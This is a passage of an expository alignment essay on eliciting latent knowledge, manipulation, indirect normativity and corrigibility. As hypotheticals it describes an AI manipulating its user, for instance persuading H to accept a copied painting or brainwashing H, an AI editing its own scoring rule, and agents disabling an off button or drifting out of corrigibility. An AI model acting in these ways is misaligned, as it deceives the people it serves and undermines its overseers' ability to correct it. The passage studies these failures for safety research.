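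Other commenters tried to work out which concepts are reflective. One listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Another objected to "marriage", because after an annulment and a divorce a Catholic priest might say the couple had never been married, while other people would say they had. Human values look reflective in at least two ways, since people care about their own feelings and want some control over their own futures. If a robot's only goal is to minimise the amount of blue stuff in the universe, that goal isn't reflective in either way.

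But when A asks whether *H* finds something easy, the answer depends on H's mind, which for A is part of the environment. One commenter imagined meeting an intelligent alien species, and thought he could learn to predict what it valued and what it found easy without using the machinery he uses to reflect on himself. Wentworth made a similar argument in answer to Yudkowsky about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally as people do, but thought that the human version might still be a natural concept for any mind that models humans. Designers could then use that concept, provided they didn't expect the AI to start caring about it automatically.

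This distinction helps de dicto service a good deal, because A needs "what H wants" only as a concept in its psychology of H. A does not have to feel H's thirst or share H's taste in paintings. Yudkowsky separately doubted whether machine learning can point an AI at a concept even when the concept is there, and he suspected this was the larger disagreement. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do so reliably either, and he puts his hopes in other methods.

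### What it takes to predict people

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that the AI's model will contain what its operator wants because the AI has to predict the operator. People pursue goals consistently enough that modelling them as doing so saves a lot of computation, so a good predictor should have fairly explicit variables for what they value. The commenter thought, less confidently, that it would also represent what people will come to value on reflection, as a person does when watching a young cousin grow up. But the commenter saw little reason for the AI's own values to be related to these variables.

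Someone objected that what people pursue differs from what they say they value. The commenter replied that a predictor needs the professed values too, because people use them to model themselves and act partly on those models. Even a want that someone repeatedly fails to put into words is useful for prediction, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict students' mistakes. The objector accepted that a very capable AI would understand all of this, but denied that either kind of value forms a coherent whole that would still be well defined in circumstances very different from any people have known.

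Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents helps separate the stronger part of this argument from the weaker. H's restaurant orders this year would reveal that H likes fish, and so would next year's. If A predicts the orders as well as H's friends do, the theorem implies that any latent A uses to explain the connection between the two years must carry that information. Neither year's orders reveal what H would want to eat after long reflection on health and the lives of animals. A may still represent this idealised want, but the theorem does not guarantee it, however well A predicts the orders.

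*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay that proposes to align AIs by learning to read their models of the world, similarly treats "what this agent values" as a concept one would expect in any mind that models another agent. But it allows that humans may be too incoherent and philosophically confused for their "values" to refer to anything definite. In that case, it suggests looking for a concept of how people try to work out their values, and having the AI help complete that process. The essay also admits that the language models of its time did not keep all their information about a subject in one place. When researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its text about the tower reflected the change, but its text about Rome didn't mention the tower. Information about "what H wants" could be scattered in a similar way, with one part of A's model using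 H's habits and another using H's opinions.

So for everyday wants, the more likely difficulty is that A has several counterparts of "what H wants" to choose from. What H tends to pursue, what H claims to value, what H would conclude after a year's thought, and what H will say on seeing the result all help A predict H, and they usually agree.

### Wants without causes

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make future AIs with brain-like motivations safe, raises what he sees as a deeper problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He considers an AI with two drives: to give people more pleasure and less suffering, and to follow their norms and respect their preferences. The first drive alone might lead the AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes worries that even with both, the first would eventually lead the AI to shift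 people's norms gradually until they approved of something like the drips. He therefore looked for a definition of manipulation precise enough to rule this out, and concluded there may not be one.

His argument starts from how people recognise wanting. We see it in things whose results we can predict even when we can't predict their movements. For example, we can predict that someone will drink their coffee without knowing the exact path their hand will take. We treat this unpredictability as part of the person, so we picture a want as a root cause that nothing else causes. Explaining the want then feels like taking something away from the person. Someone who learns that a hormone from their empty stomach is making them want food may feel slightly like a puppet.

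Our idea of manipulation depends on this picture. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, we attribute the press to Bob's will rather than theirs and say that he manipulated them. But every want has earlier causes, such as genes, upbringing and last week's conversations. Byrnes expects a very capable AI's concepts to track the world as it really is. The better it models people, the less sense it can make of a choice that is truly their own. Someone balancing a pile of rocks does not ask what the rocks would choose for themselves. People also blur the distinction further because they tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

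Suppose H wants the original painting back. A can try to recover it, with a 60% chance of success, or spend a month persuading H that a perfect copy is just as good, with a 95% chance of success. If A ranks plans by whether H will end up with what H wants, it chooses persuasion, which need not involve any deception. If it succeeds, H really does want the copy by the end of the month, and a direct translator would correctly report that H has what H wants. Unlike the conflater, which mistook approval for wants, A is not mistaken about either, so an honest translation would not reveal a problem.

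A could instead aim at what H wants *today*. It would then try to recover the painting, but it would also have no reason to tell H anything that might lead H to want something better. Byrnes goes through a number of ways to allow good influence and exclude bad, and finds none that he can use:

| Proposal | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Penalise any change in what H wants, compared with what H would want if the AI did nothing | Plain facts change what people want |
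| Call influence counsel if it moves H towards what H would conclude after unlimited reflection | The conclusion may not be well defined, and he knows of no training method that would produce so abstract an aim |
| Define an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means | Someone brainwashed into making paperclips, and clever about it, still counts as an agent |
| Forbid the AI from steering what H ends up wanting | To explain something difficult, the AI must care whether H understands it, and beliefs and desires are entangled |
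| Penalise large effects on the world | Good advice can have large effects |
| Let people judge which kinds of influence are good | The AI could gradually shift how they judge |

Byrnes considers the objection that people help one another while using this confused picture. Perhaps an AI could too, just as an engineer can calculate routes to the moon although the moon still seems to follow her home at night. But the engineer calculates with physics and ignores the impression, and an AI that plans with an accurate model of people might similarly drop the idea of manipulation. Byrnes adds that people who become good at influencing others mostly make full use of that skill and think of it as inspiration or leadership.

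### What the replies rescue

Several commenters thought that Byrnes had conceded too much. One pointed out that control theory already has an unmysterious concept similar to wanting. In control theory, a system controls for something if it acts to push an error signal towards zero. A thermostat controls for temperature in this sense, and asking what caused it to do so doesn't undermine the description. Byrnes agreed that well-defined notions of optimisation overlap with much of what people mean by wanting. He maintained only that the everyday idea also has an incoherent part.

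Another commenter defined deception without mentioning free will. Under this definition, A deceives H when A tells H falsehoods or half-truths, H predictably forms false beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in ways that further A's preferences. This covers Bob's button, but not the month of truthful persuasion about the painting.

Max Harms, who had proposed the first fix in the table, replied that it was meant to protect only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. The AI could still tell him that a shop had closed, which would change his plans but not his values. It should not tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes then edited his post to say that his objection might be overstated, though he still had no idea how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract goal. Harms's distinction protects H's painting if H wants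 the original for its own sake. But to apply it, A must already have separate representations of H's values and H's beliefs, so part of the manipulation problem becomes a translation problem again.

A further reply borrows the reflection principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In symbols, a person's present probability for X should satisfy

P_now(X | P_later(X) = p) = p

In other words, if you learned that you would later give X a probability of p, you should adopt p now. The principle fails when you expect to be drunk or deceived later. The commenter calls a change of opinion legitimate if the person would defer to the new opinion beforehand. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more after trying it, because they don't consider that change legitimate. Likewise, H could say today whether wanting the copy next month would show that the copy was good enough,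 or only that someone had manipulated H. A could ask H about this, but the commenter expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values.

Wentworth offered a reason to think that a simple principle exists. A general intelligence has to split problems into subproblems, and if the part working on one subproblem could overwrite the other parts' goals, the system couldn't do anything difficult. He concluded that any working general intelligence must have some way for its parts to help without manipulating each other. He called the argument frustratingly non-constructive because it doesn't show how the parts do this. Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts. He thinks people who concentrate on one subproblem keep the wider goal at the back of their minds, much as they interpret one corner of a painting in light of the rest. Others answered that people do lose sight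 of the wider goal, and that something must still explain why they usually recover it.

### Interpretations that make the answers true

Even if A's model contains H's wants, the labels that H gives in training may not single them out. In logic, an interpretation assigns each word to something, in this case something in A's internal state. Training selects for an interpretation that makes H's answers true, and there may be many. A reporter that uses any of them is honest under that interpretation, even if it assigns "diamond" to A's representation of eggs.

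Some bad dictionaries fit by accident. Suppose A has a million yes-or-no features unrelated to H's wants, each as random as a coin flip, and H has labelled 20 outcomes as wanted or unwanted. A feature matches all 20 labels with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so we should expect about one to fit. If the reporter can also take a majority vote of any three features, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ combinations, of which about 160 billion fit. More labels soon remove these accidental fits, and with 60 labels the expected number of fitting combinations is below one.

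More labels don't help if the reporter constructs its interpretation of A's internal state to fit them. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have methods for constructing one. A reporter could similarly predict what H will say and then construct an interpretation of A's internal state that makes it true. This reporter would appear to be translating, but it would be as misleading as a human simulator.

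To exclude such dictionaries, designers have to consider how A's model uses a feature as well as when the feature is on. They could train the reporter on the work of experts who analyze the inner workings of networks, or trace a feature from when it first appeared in training. For "want", they could check whether changing the feature changes A's predictions in the right ways. If A's model stops representing H as wanting fish, it should also stop predicting that H will try another restaurant when the first one has run out of fish. An invented reading would fail this test, and a feature for what H *says* about fish might fail too, if H's words and actions differ in A's model.

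### A false theory with a usable translation

One of Byrnes's premises is that people have a false theory of what wanting is. A case from Christiano and colleagues shows why this need not prevent translation. In it, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such a pattern, they want the AI to say that miasma was present. Something real produces these patterns, and "miasma" can refer to that. But if a bioterrorist got hold of the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should not attribute the illness to miasma, even though the overseers might. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would not hold a wrong answer about miasma against an ELK method, because the right answer is a matter for philosophy.

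The word "want" can be translated in the same way. H may think that wants have no causes, while A knows that they do. But if H orders fish, goes elsewhere when there is none and complains when served chicken, something real causes this behavior, and A can treat that cause as the want. A case similar to the bioterrorist example can also arise here. If a blackmailer makes H order chicken every night, H's orders look like those of someone who loves chicken, but A should not conclude that H wants it for its own sake.

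Another of their cases, which bears on persuasion, involves an AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing fields. Someone asks it whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. It should say yes if nothing has happened to the chair, and no if somebody has swapped it for a lookalike. The right answer depends on why the chair looks as it does. Similarly, H might come to prefer the copy because H learned more about paintings, or because A searched through thousands of arguments for those that would have this effect. An accurate model of H would include that difference, so better knowledge of causes need not remove it.

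Byrnes could reply that a good teacher also searches for arguments that work. But the teacher would argue for something else if the facts were different, whereas A would have argued for the copy regardless. This difference seems real where there is a fact to be right about, but it doesn't help with a pure question of value if no fact settles it. Answers to plain factual questions also wouldn't expose every case of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues have a separate plan for subtle manipulation, which the next section discusses.

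### Electron, miasma or neither

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes another way wants could be real. Harry Potter does not exist, but people can learn about him and make predictions, because thousands of pages and images are easier to summarise as depictions of one boy. On this view, a person's values are whatever best summarises the reward signals in their brain. If someone who thought they valued power finds that they hate trampling on others to get it, and always would have, they have learned about their values, whereas if pregnancy or ageing permanently alters the signals, their values have changed. The essay acknowledges that this is an empirical bet, since the signals might not have any such summary.

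A commenter gave the example of rats that dislike very salty water until they are short of salt, and then like it. It is simpler to say that the rats always valued a healthy balance than that their values changed. Another commenter, arguing much as Byrnes does, objected to the essay's claim that a drug "hacks" the signals. Some users say it does, while others say they love the drug. They differ in whether they regard the urge as their own, and the signals may not be enough to determine who is right.

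If wants are like electrons, A's aim has a definite target, and the remaining problem is training A to use the right variable, as discussed in the previous section. That may be nearly true of thirst. Most everyday wants seem closer to miasma, in that H's theory of them is partly wrong but they still have a usable translation, with some borderline cases. An AI can try to do what H wants in this sense and usually be clearly right or wrong about it. In borderline cases, it would have to ask H or leave the choice open.

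The idealised wants in Christiano's definition are the most likely to resemble neither. H might reach different conclusions after reading different books and having different conversations, and there may be no fact that makes one conclusion correct. In that case, "what H would want on reflection" does not name a latent fact, a human simulator cannot be wrong about it, and the two reporters no longer differ on that part of H's wants. But A's behaviour helps determine what H reads and whom H talks to, so if A aims to satisfy H's eventual wants, it can still steer H towards the wants that are easiest to satisfy.

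## Whether answers to plain factual questions are enough

If nobody can say exactly what H would want on reflection, A might do better to leave that question to H. Christiano and colleagues hope A can do this by honestly answering ordinary questions, such as whether H is alive and has eaten. They think achieving a good future is much like protecting the diamond in the SmartVault. If AIs keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. A would then need translations of "alive" and "fed" but not of "what H wants", and narrow elicitation should supply the first two.

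### Why the people on camera look well

Suppose a camera shows people living the lives they want. The expected explanation is that the AI met their needs, they carried on as normal, and a working camera recorded them. But many other histories would produce the same video. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointed at a moving picture. The people might be automata, or actors trained to seem happy. They might even be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

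Narrow elicitation has to distinguish the expected history from all of these, but it doesn't have to explain what happened instead. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer from the AI, as long as it didn't claim that the expected history was true. In all the other histories, things look normal only because someone worked to make them look that way. A moving picture could show almost anything, so if it shows people eating breakfast, someone chose that scene. Similarly, whoever swapped the chair for a lookalike chose one that matched.

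Whether an answer is wrong depends on which explanations people already have. Suppose Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. People have no explanation for such a choice beyond randomness, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation even if the machines produced the 7. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People can explain this answer: he knows the capital and is inclined to be honest. If the machines have replaced the part of his brain that would have recalled the answer, it is plainly false that he said "Paris" because he learned it in school.

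Asking for causes also helps when a concept is vague. Suppose H asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch. There may be no clear answer to whether the result is a strawberry, because people have never settled which arrangements of atoms count. Christiano and colleagues don't require a clear answer in such cases. But H may want a strawberry that came from a strawberry plant, and can ask whether this one did. H can then ask whether the plant grew from a seed, where that seed came from, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. Nobody doubts that this earlier plant was a strawberry plant, so H can get the kind of strawberry they want without defining "strawberry".

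Christiano and colleagues hope to treat human safety in the same way. H can't say what "safe" would mean for every conceivable being, but can ask whether tomorrow's H came about through eating, sleeping and seeing friends. They add that if it becomes ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to answer correctly in such cases.

### Choosing who decides

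A still needs some way to choose between plans. H could ask, "How good are the consequences of this plan?", but that is far outside narrow elicitation. H may not even have the concepts to judge the distant future, for instance if it contains an alien form of life that might or might not matter morally. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that H judge only the near future and delegate the rest. Their proposal is a form of indirect normativity, which means specifying a process for working out what is good instead of saying what is good. In a world without chance, it works like this:

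1. A considers many possible actions and predicts which people each would lead to. For example, there is the H of tomorrow if A locks the door tonight, and the H of tomorrow if A doesn't.
2. H asks A factual questions about what happens to these people over the next 24 hours. If one of them misses a meal and the other doesn't, H will probably prefer the one who ate. H picks the person whose decisions H would most trust, called H₁. This is usually a version of H from the near future, but H can pick someone else who seems wiser.
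3. A predicts whom H₁ would pick from the same possibilities, given the same sort of answers. That person is H₂, who picks H₃, and so on.
4. After a very long chain, A predicts how much the last delegate would like each action that A could take now, and chooses on that basis.

In this procedure, "what H wants" means what the last delegate would approve of, which gives some content to the "hard-to-define idealization" in Christiano's definition. The procedure uses both ways of translating. A direct translator has to report what happens to the delegates, or an actor who looks like H could join the chain. But A also predicts what each delegate would say, as a human simulator would. This is less worrying than predicting H's verdict on a status page, because H has checked the condition of H₁ and chosen to defer to H₁'s judgement. The procedure also doesn't require there to be a fact about what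 H would want on reflection. If H could reach different conclusions by different routes, H's choice of delegates helps determine the route.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect A to predict in any detail the opinions of people at the end of such a chain. Whatever those people want, they will be unhappy if they have no power to get it. So A can keep H safe, acquire resources and influence on H's behalf, and wait for instructions. An AI that sought power for itself would have to reason in much the same way about resources for future copies of itself. The only extra things A has to understand are what H means by "safe" and how H wants to develop. If no AI can gain lasting influence over the future, A's inability to do so does no harm.

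Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI pursues complex plans to gain influence and keep its options open.
- People are content for AIs mostly to wait while people work out what is good, and meanwhile to do only the basics by current moral standards.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
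- The people taking part are basically reasonable and can do basic reasoning about their situation.

The first assumption seems the most likely to fail if AIs compete, because an AI that spends effort feeding and guarding people may lose to one that doesn't. The fourth has to hold at every step in the chain, and small errors add up. Suppose each daily choice of delegate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an irreversible mistake. The chance of avoiding one for 30 years is then 0.9999¹⁰⁹⁵⁰, or about one in three. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live this way, since each day's choices affect who they will be tomorrow. They think this risk is essentially inevitable, and they mainly want to ensure that people who choose to change slowly and carefully don't lose out to others.

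That reply doesn't address a difficulty that the procedure creates. A delegate may discover that things went wrong earlier, perhaps because A never acquired the means to get them food. A needs to know this now, while it can still choose a different action. But if A chooses differently, that delegate will never exist, so a delegate who realises this might prefer to say that all is well. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that using delegates' regrets to guide A introduces significant complexities, and they don't claim that their proposal is precise or complete.

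### An advertisement for paperclips

After 24 hours, H can tell whether they have eaten, but may not be able to tell whether a conversation has changed their mind in a way they would not have endorsed. Narrow elicitation would not reveal such a change. It can distinguish people who are safe, for reasons they don't understand, from people who are dead but look happy on camera. But it treats anything people can't model as noise, so it cannot distinguish real noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

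Christiano and colleagues give an example in which H watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. Five years later, H decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends all their time making them. H could not have seen anything wrong at any point in those five years. If A judges outcomes by what H eventually concludes, it will count the advertisement as a great success.

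Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone can define manipulation well enough for an AI to avoid it. Christiano and colleagues try to manage without a definition by relying on the rarity of subtle manipulation, which happens only when someone selects their actions very carefully. H could have watched many other advertisements and, not knowing their effects, would have been about equally happy to watch any of them. After watching almost any of them, H would think a world devoted to paperclips was pretty bad. So A should average over the futures that look equally good to H in advance.

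Suppose there are 1,000 such advertisements. H would give the paperclip world 5 points out of 100 after seeing any of 999 of them, and 100 points after seeing the one the marketer chose. An AI that asks only the H who saw the marketer's choice scores that world at 100. The average over all 1,000 advertisements is (999 × 5 + 100) / 1,000, or about 5.1. If H would give an ordinary future 10 points after seeing the marketer's choice and 80 after seeing any of the others, that future's average is about 79.9, and A chooses it.

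The same remedy would help with the plan to persuade H that a copy of the painting is as good as the original. H could have many different conversations over the month, has no strong preference between them, and would still want the original after nearly all of them. Only the arguments that A searched for would make H want the copy, so averaging over the possible conversations would remove most of the benefit of persuasion.

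Christiano and colleagues add another safeguard against manipulation by A itself. A might find it much easier to make people pleased with the outcome than to earn money for them in a competitive economy. They would therefore have each possible future judged by people who don't live in it, so that A couldn't raise its score by making the inhabitants easy to please. A drawback is that the judges may have different preferences from anyone who has to live in that future.

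Averaging also removes some influences that H might later be glad of. Suppose one book in a thousand would give H a sound argument for treating animals better. In advance, H has no reason to prefer that book to the others, so its effect on H's values looks just like the effect of the marketer's advertisement. H can protect some kinds of influence by asking for them, for example by choosing to hear a particular friend's advice. But if H can't tell whether that friend is helping or manipulating, averaging won't help H find out.

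The remedy also depends on which alternatives A includes in the average. If two marketers both want more paperclips, each may be ready to make H fond of paperclips if the other fails. Changing only one marketer's choice would then leave H just as fond of them, so A would have to vary both choices at once. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether an AI could answer questions about what other agents might have done, since A might know that an adversary exists without knowing any of the actions the adversary considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that whatever abstract reasoning lets A predict the adversary's effects would also let it predict what would happen without the adversary's influence.

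### A change in the air

Rare causes are not always bad ones, though. Christiano and colleagues imagine a slight change in the air's composition or pressure that has no obvious effect at first but slowly drives people crazy. Someone watching from outside might never see a clear sign that anything was wrong. A compares many possible atmospheres that look equally good to H, and people eventually go crazy in most of them. The normal atmosphere is the exception, so averaging counts against the conclusions that people would reach while breathing it.

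Averaging cannot distinguish a rare condition that people need in order to think well from one that an adversary has selected. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let other arguments override the average. They would favour the normal atmosphere because it is the most similar to the conditions people have lived in until now. They don't propose simply favouring the default, since it may include the marketer. Where A is unsure, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly.

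They see this as a general problem with rapid technological change rather than an alignment problem. This seems partly right, since people could alter their own air without any AI. But A would still have to judge which similarities to the past matter. A new medicine and a new atmosphere both depart from what people are used to, and H may want only one of them. A can't determine which departures H would accept just by getting answers about the composition of the air.

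### Whether facts can teach a concept without values

In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, the AI safety educator Robert Miles points out that ELK is designed to avoid having to learn human values by learning human concepts instead. The training data would include questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but not "Should we go ahead with this plan?" Miles argues that such data cannot show how to extend a concept to situations far outside the data, because people revise their concepts when they meet something new enough, and how they revise them depends on what they value.

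For instance, the organisers of a paragliding event might divide pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. Which documents the pilot holds is a plain fact, but the organisers still have to decide whether to treat the pilot as qualified. That depends on whether they care more about the law or about safety.

A more formal version of the argument supposes that an automatic method can find reporters using only data from an "easy set" of cases that people can judge perfectly. The reporter it finds is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. We can then add that case to the easy set and run the method again. If every round succeeds, the set of cases we can answer keeps growing, and if we can always find a suitable predictor, the process stops only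 when it covers every case. A finite set of answers about diamonds would then determine how to apply the word "diamond" in situations nobody has imagined.

The method might instead stop at the right point, but choosing that point seems to require values too. Suppose a robot surgeon could turn H's dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve on ordinary food. A reporter should not simply call this dog healthy. Yet moving the dog or turning it round is harmless, and a mirror-image diamond would be just as good as the original. To tell which changes matter, a reporter apparently needs information about what H cares about in dogs and in diamonds. The people who developed this argument looked for a proof that such a method is impossible but didn't find one.

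There are several objections to repeating this process. A reporter could keep improving forever but make little overall progress. Suppose the task is to decide whether an essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only short essays. A reporter could learn to ignore one blank space at the end of a slightly longer essay, then two, then three. Each round adds new cases, but the reporter only learns to ignore more blank spaces. The first guarantee is also unrealistic, since no reporter's answers can be completely certain. If each new "yes" has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 of them are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Repetition also can't add evidence, so if the original data don't determine what "diamond" means in a strange case, answers derived from those data don't either.

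A more direct defense of narrow elicitation is that it excludes cases where the question has no clear answer. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" when someone has taken the diamond apart and rebuilt it from its molecules. A planner that looks for a clear "yes" could then keep the diamond in one piece without finding out what H would say about the rebuilt one. Similarly, if every pilot in the data is either both licensed and experienced or neither, a reporter could notice this and decline to judge someone who is only one of the two.

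The mirror-image dog makes it harder to say what counts as a clear answer, since someone who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules would examine the dog and call it healthy. Asking about causes helps, because the dog's body did not get that way by growing and eating. If H asks why the dog looks healthy, an honest reporter has to mention something beyond H's understanding. H can then refuse the operation, or ask whether the dog will be able to eat, which is a plain factual question. But H would get the same warning about a mirror-image diamond, and about a new operation that really cures the dog. If H refuses everything that comes with this warning, H loses much of the benefit of a capable AI.

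So the argument does not show that narrow elicitation is impossible. A can avoid strange cases without knowing how H would extend the concept of a healthy dog, but H then loses any benefits those cases would bring. If H wants the benefits of some strange cases and not others, A needs to know more about H's values.

### Two bets on avoiding the problem

Christiano and colleagues find that people who are optimistic about alignment in practice seem to rely, often implicitly, on one of two bets. The first is that ELK will be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AIs. If honesty on easy questions doesn't carry over to hard ones, some other method might work, such as mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations. If this bet is right, the mismatch between human concepts and the AI's never causes serious trouble, and an assistant that tries to do what H wants might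 learn to translate correctly between them from fairly ordinary training.

The other bet is that ELK will be a problem only for superintelligent AIs, and that weaker AIs can help find a solution before then by working on tasks that break down into pieces people can check. In one method, debate, two AIs argue about an answer and a person judges between them. In another, recursive reward modelling, AIs trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate AIs on harder ones. H could then supervise an assistant without trusting a translation that H cannot check, but only if every important part of the work breaks down into checkable pieces.

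Christiano and colleagues had not spoken to anyone who thought both that ELK would be a real problem in practice and that people could simply live with it. They illustrate that position by imagining that AIs are building a complicated factory in Tanzania. People can't tell whether the factory will make tiny drones to kill everyone, but they keep trusting the AIs.

Christiano and colleagues would rather have a solution that works in the worst case than rely on either bet, but they think worst-case research would improve the odds of both. If ELK may turn out to be easy, knowing exactly how the best training methods could fail helps experimenters decide what to measure. If people are relying on weaker AIs, knowing where ELK fails helps them decide how far to trust debate and similar methods, and in particular when it is unsafe to train an AI on the final result of a subtask without being able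 to follow how it got there.

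## Whether deference, questions and approval can stand in for translation

If an assistant stops when H says stop, checks before doing anything drastic and doesn't lie, it can misunderstand a good deal of what H wants without doing lasting harm, because H can step in. Alignment researchers call such an AI corrigible. If corrigibility requires much less translation than serving H's wants in full, A could start out corrigible and learn the rest under H's supervision.

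*Corrigibility* (Christiano 2017) argues that an AI needs much less to try to do what its operator wants. Christiano uses the word broadly, for an AI that helps its operators find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed, clarify their preferences and keep effective control of their resources.

### A rough idea of the operator's preferences

Christiano has in mind an agent that serves H's short-term preferences, such as how H would like it to act in the next few minutes. Some of these preferences are about the agent itself. When H presses the off button, the agent turns off because H prefers that, and it needs no special machinery to do so. H also has preferences about whether the agent resists changes to its goals. Christiano therefore thinks it is an exception to the usual worry that nearly any capable agent will resist such changes, since a changed agent would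 no longer pursue its original goals.

A needs only a crude model of H to predict that H, like other people, wants a robot to turn off when H presses the button and doesn't want it to lie. Suppose H would rate obeying the button at 95 out of 100 and disabling it at 5, and A's guesses about H's ratings are off by up to 20 points. A would still rank obeying above disabling. With the same errors, A could easily choose wrongly between two holidays that H would rate at 70 and 60.

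An agent that knows H's preferences only roughly also knows that H would like it to know them better. So it accepts corrections, and if it builds another AI, it tries to give that AI H's preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an agent that starts out corrigible enough will become more so. He contrasts this agent with one that defers to H only because deferring serves long-term values the two share. If that agent's values turn out to differ slightly from H's, the two become adversaries and the agent stops deferring.

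Christiano admits that some small changes could still push an agent out of the basin, and that he mostly sets aside whether its predictions stay reliable in situations unlike its training. A critic later described how an agent might drift out. A corrigible AI reads a psychology textbook and realises that its operator cares deeply about her best friend. It tends to adopt her attitudes to people, so it starts to care about the friend too. It then resolves to obey the operator unless she tries to hurt him, which means it is no longer fully corrigible, though it never intended to change. A defender of Christiano's view replied that an AI with any goal might drift like this. That seems right, but the basin was supposed to give corrigible agents a way to notice and correct their own drift, and this AI would not regard its exception as an error.

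The argument also assumes that the agent is learning about the right thing. The conflater, which takes "what H wants" to mean "what H would approve of", would accept any correction that helped it predict H's approval. It could keep improving at this without getting any better at doing what H wants.

### Asking how happy the operator would be

Christiano proposed in 2014 that an AI might openly aim at approval. An approval-directed agent is a human simulator by design. For each action *a* it considers, it predicts how H would answer "how happy would you be if I did *a*?", and it takes the action with the best predicted answer.

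In the SmartVault, though, the human judges the video a plan would produce, while here H judges the plan itself. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes 2026) explains why this matters, following an earlier discussion by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. An AI that maximises the output of its scoring rule will edit the rule to give higher scores. One that evaluates plans by its present rule will reject that edit, because it achieves nothing the present rule values. Similarly, an AI that maximises H's future evaluation has a reason to brainwash H, but one that consults the present H does not, because the present H would hate the idea.

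However, H's answer depends on how A describes the plan. Suppose H grows apples and has asked A to get rid of the aphids. A could use soap, which H would rate at 70, or a new compound that works faster but that A can foresee will kill H's bees by next spring. H would rate *a* at 85 if it is "spray the trees with the new compound", because H knows nothing against the compound, but at 5 if it is "spray the trees with the new compound, which will kill your bees". A can predict both answers. Whether it uses the compound depends on whether the description includes what A knows, in words H understands, and writing such a description is the direct translator's job.

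Asking for H's approval moves the translation from H's answer to A's description. A commenter trying to summarise Christiano's proposal stated explicitly the assumption that the overseer can correct the agent's mistakes provided that the agent has no information hidden from the overseer. Meeting that condition would require something close to a solution to ELK.

The human simulator is harmless where H can see everything that matters about the action, as with the off button or an email that H could read before A sends it. It is also harmless where the question is how H would react. If A wonders whether H would mind an interruption, it only needs to predict well what H would say. Christiano adds that some failures would be mild. If H were too apathetic to rate actions carefully, A would be apathetic too, and wouldn't aggressively pursue a mistaken version of H's goals.

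H's ratings also have to reflect what is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, A is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that H knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If H rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so A crosses. If H instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so A takes the detour.

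Byrnes raises two further difficulties. First, nobody could employ enough people to rate the billions or trillions of plans that advanced AIs would consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for H, whose ratings may differ from those of the real H. Second, H can't sensibly rate plans that H doesn't understand. In Byrnes's example, an AI inventing nanotechnology considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Christiano's answer was iterated amplification, which strengthens the overseer along with the agent by having a person work with many copies of the current AI to supervise the next one. Byrnes doesn't believe this would work for very powerful AIs.

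Byrnes does think that people sometimes behave like approval-directed agents. Someone who admires an honest friend and takes pride in being honest too would love that friend's approval, but wouldn't want to get it by a trick. Even if the trick might impress the real friend, the person planning it imagines the friend being appalled. A commenter pointed out that nothing corrects the imagined friend if that friend's opinions drift away from what is good. Byrnes agrees that he has no plan for building a safe AI on this basis.

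### How much each kind of deference needs

Corrigibility covers several behaviours, and A has to recognise different things to carry out each of them:

| Behaviour | What A has to recognise |
|---|---|
| Shutting down on command | The command, who may give it, and everything that has to stop |
| Asking before acting | Which choices H would want to make, and how to describe them |
| Not deceiving H | Where H's beliefs would differ from what A takes to be so |
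| Not manipulating H | Which ways of changing H's mind H would object to |

Shutting down on command requires A to know the least. A has to tell a real command from a forged one, and if it has left another program running to finish the job, it has to know that H wants that stopped too. But it doesn't have to judge whether H is right to give the command.

Asking requires more of A, because A has to notice that a choice matters to H. In the orchard, A might not ask about the new compound if it thinks of the choice as a detail of chemistry. If it does ask, it still has the problem of describing the compound.

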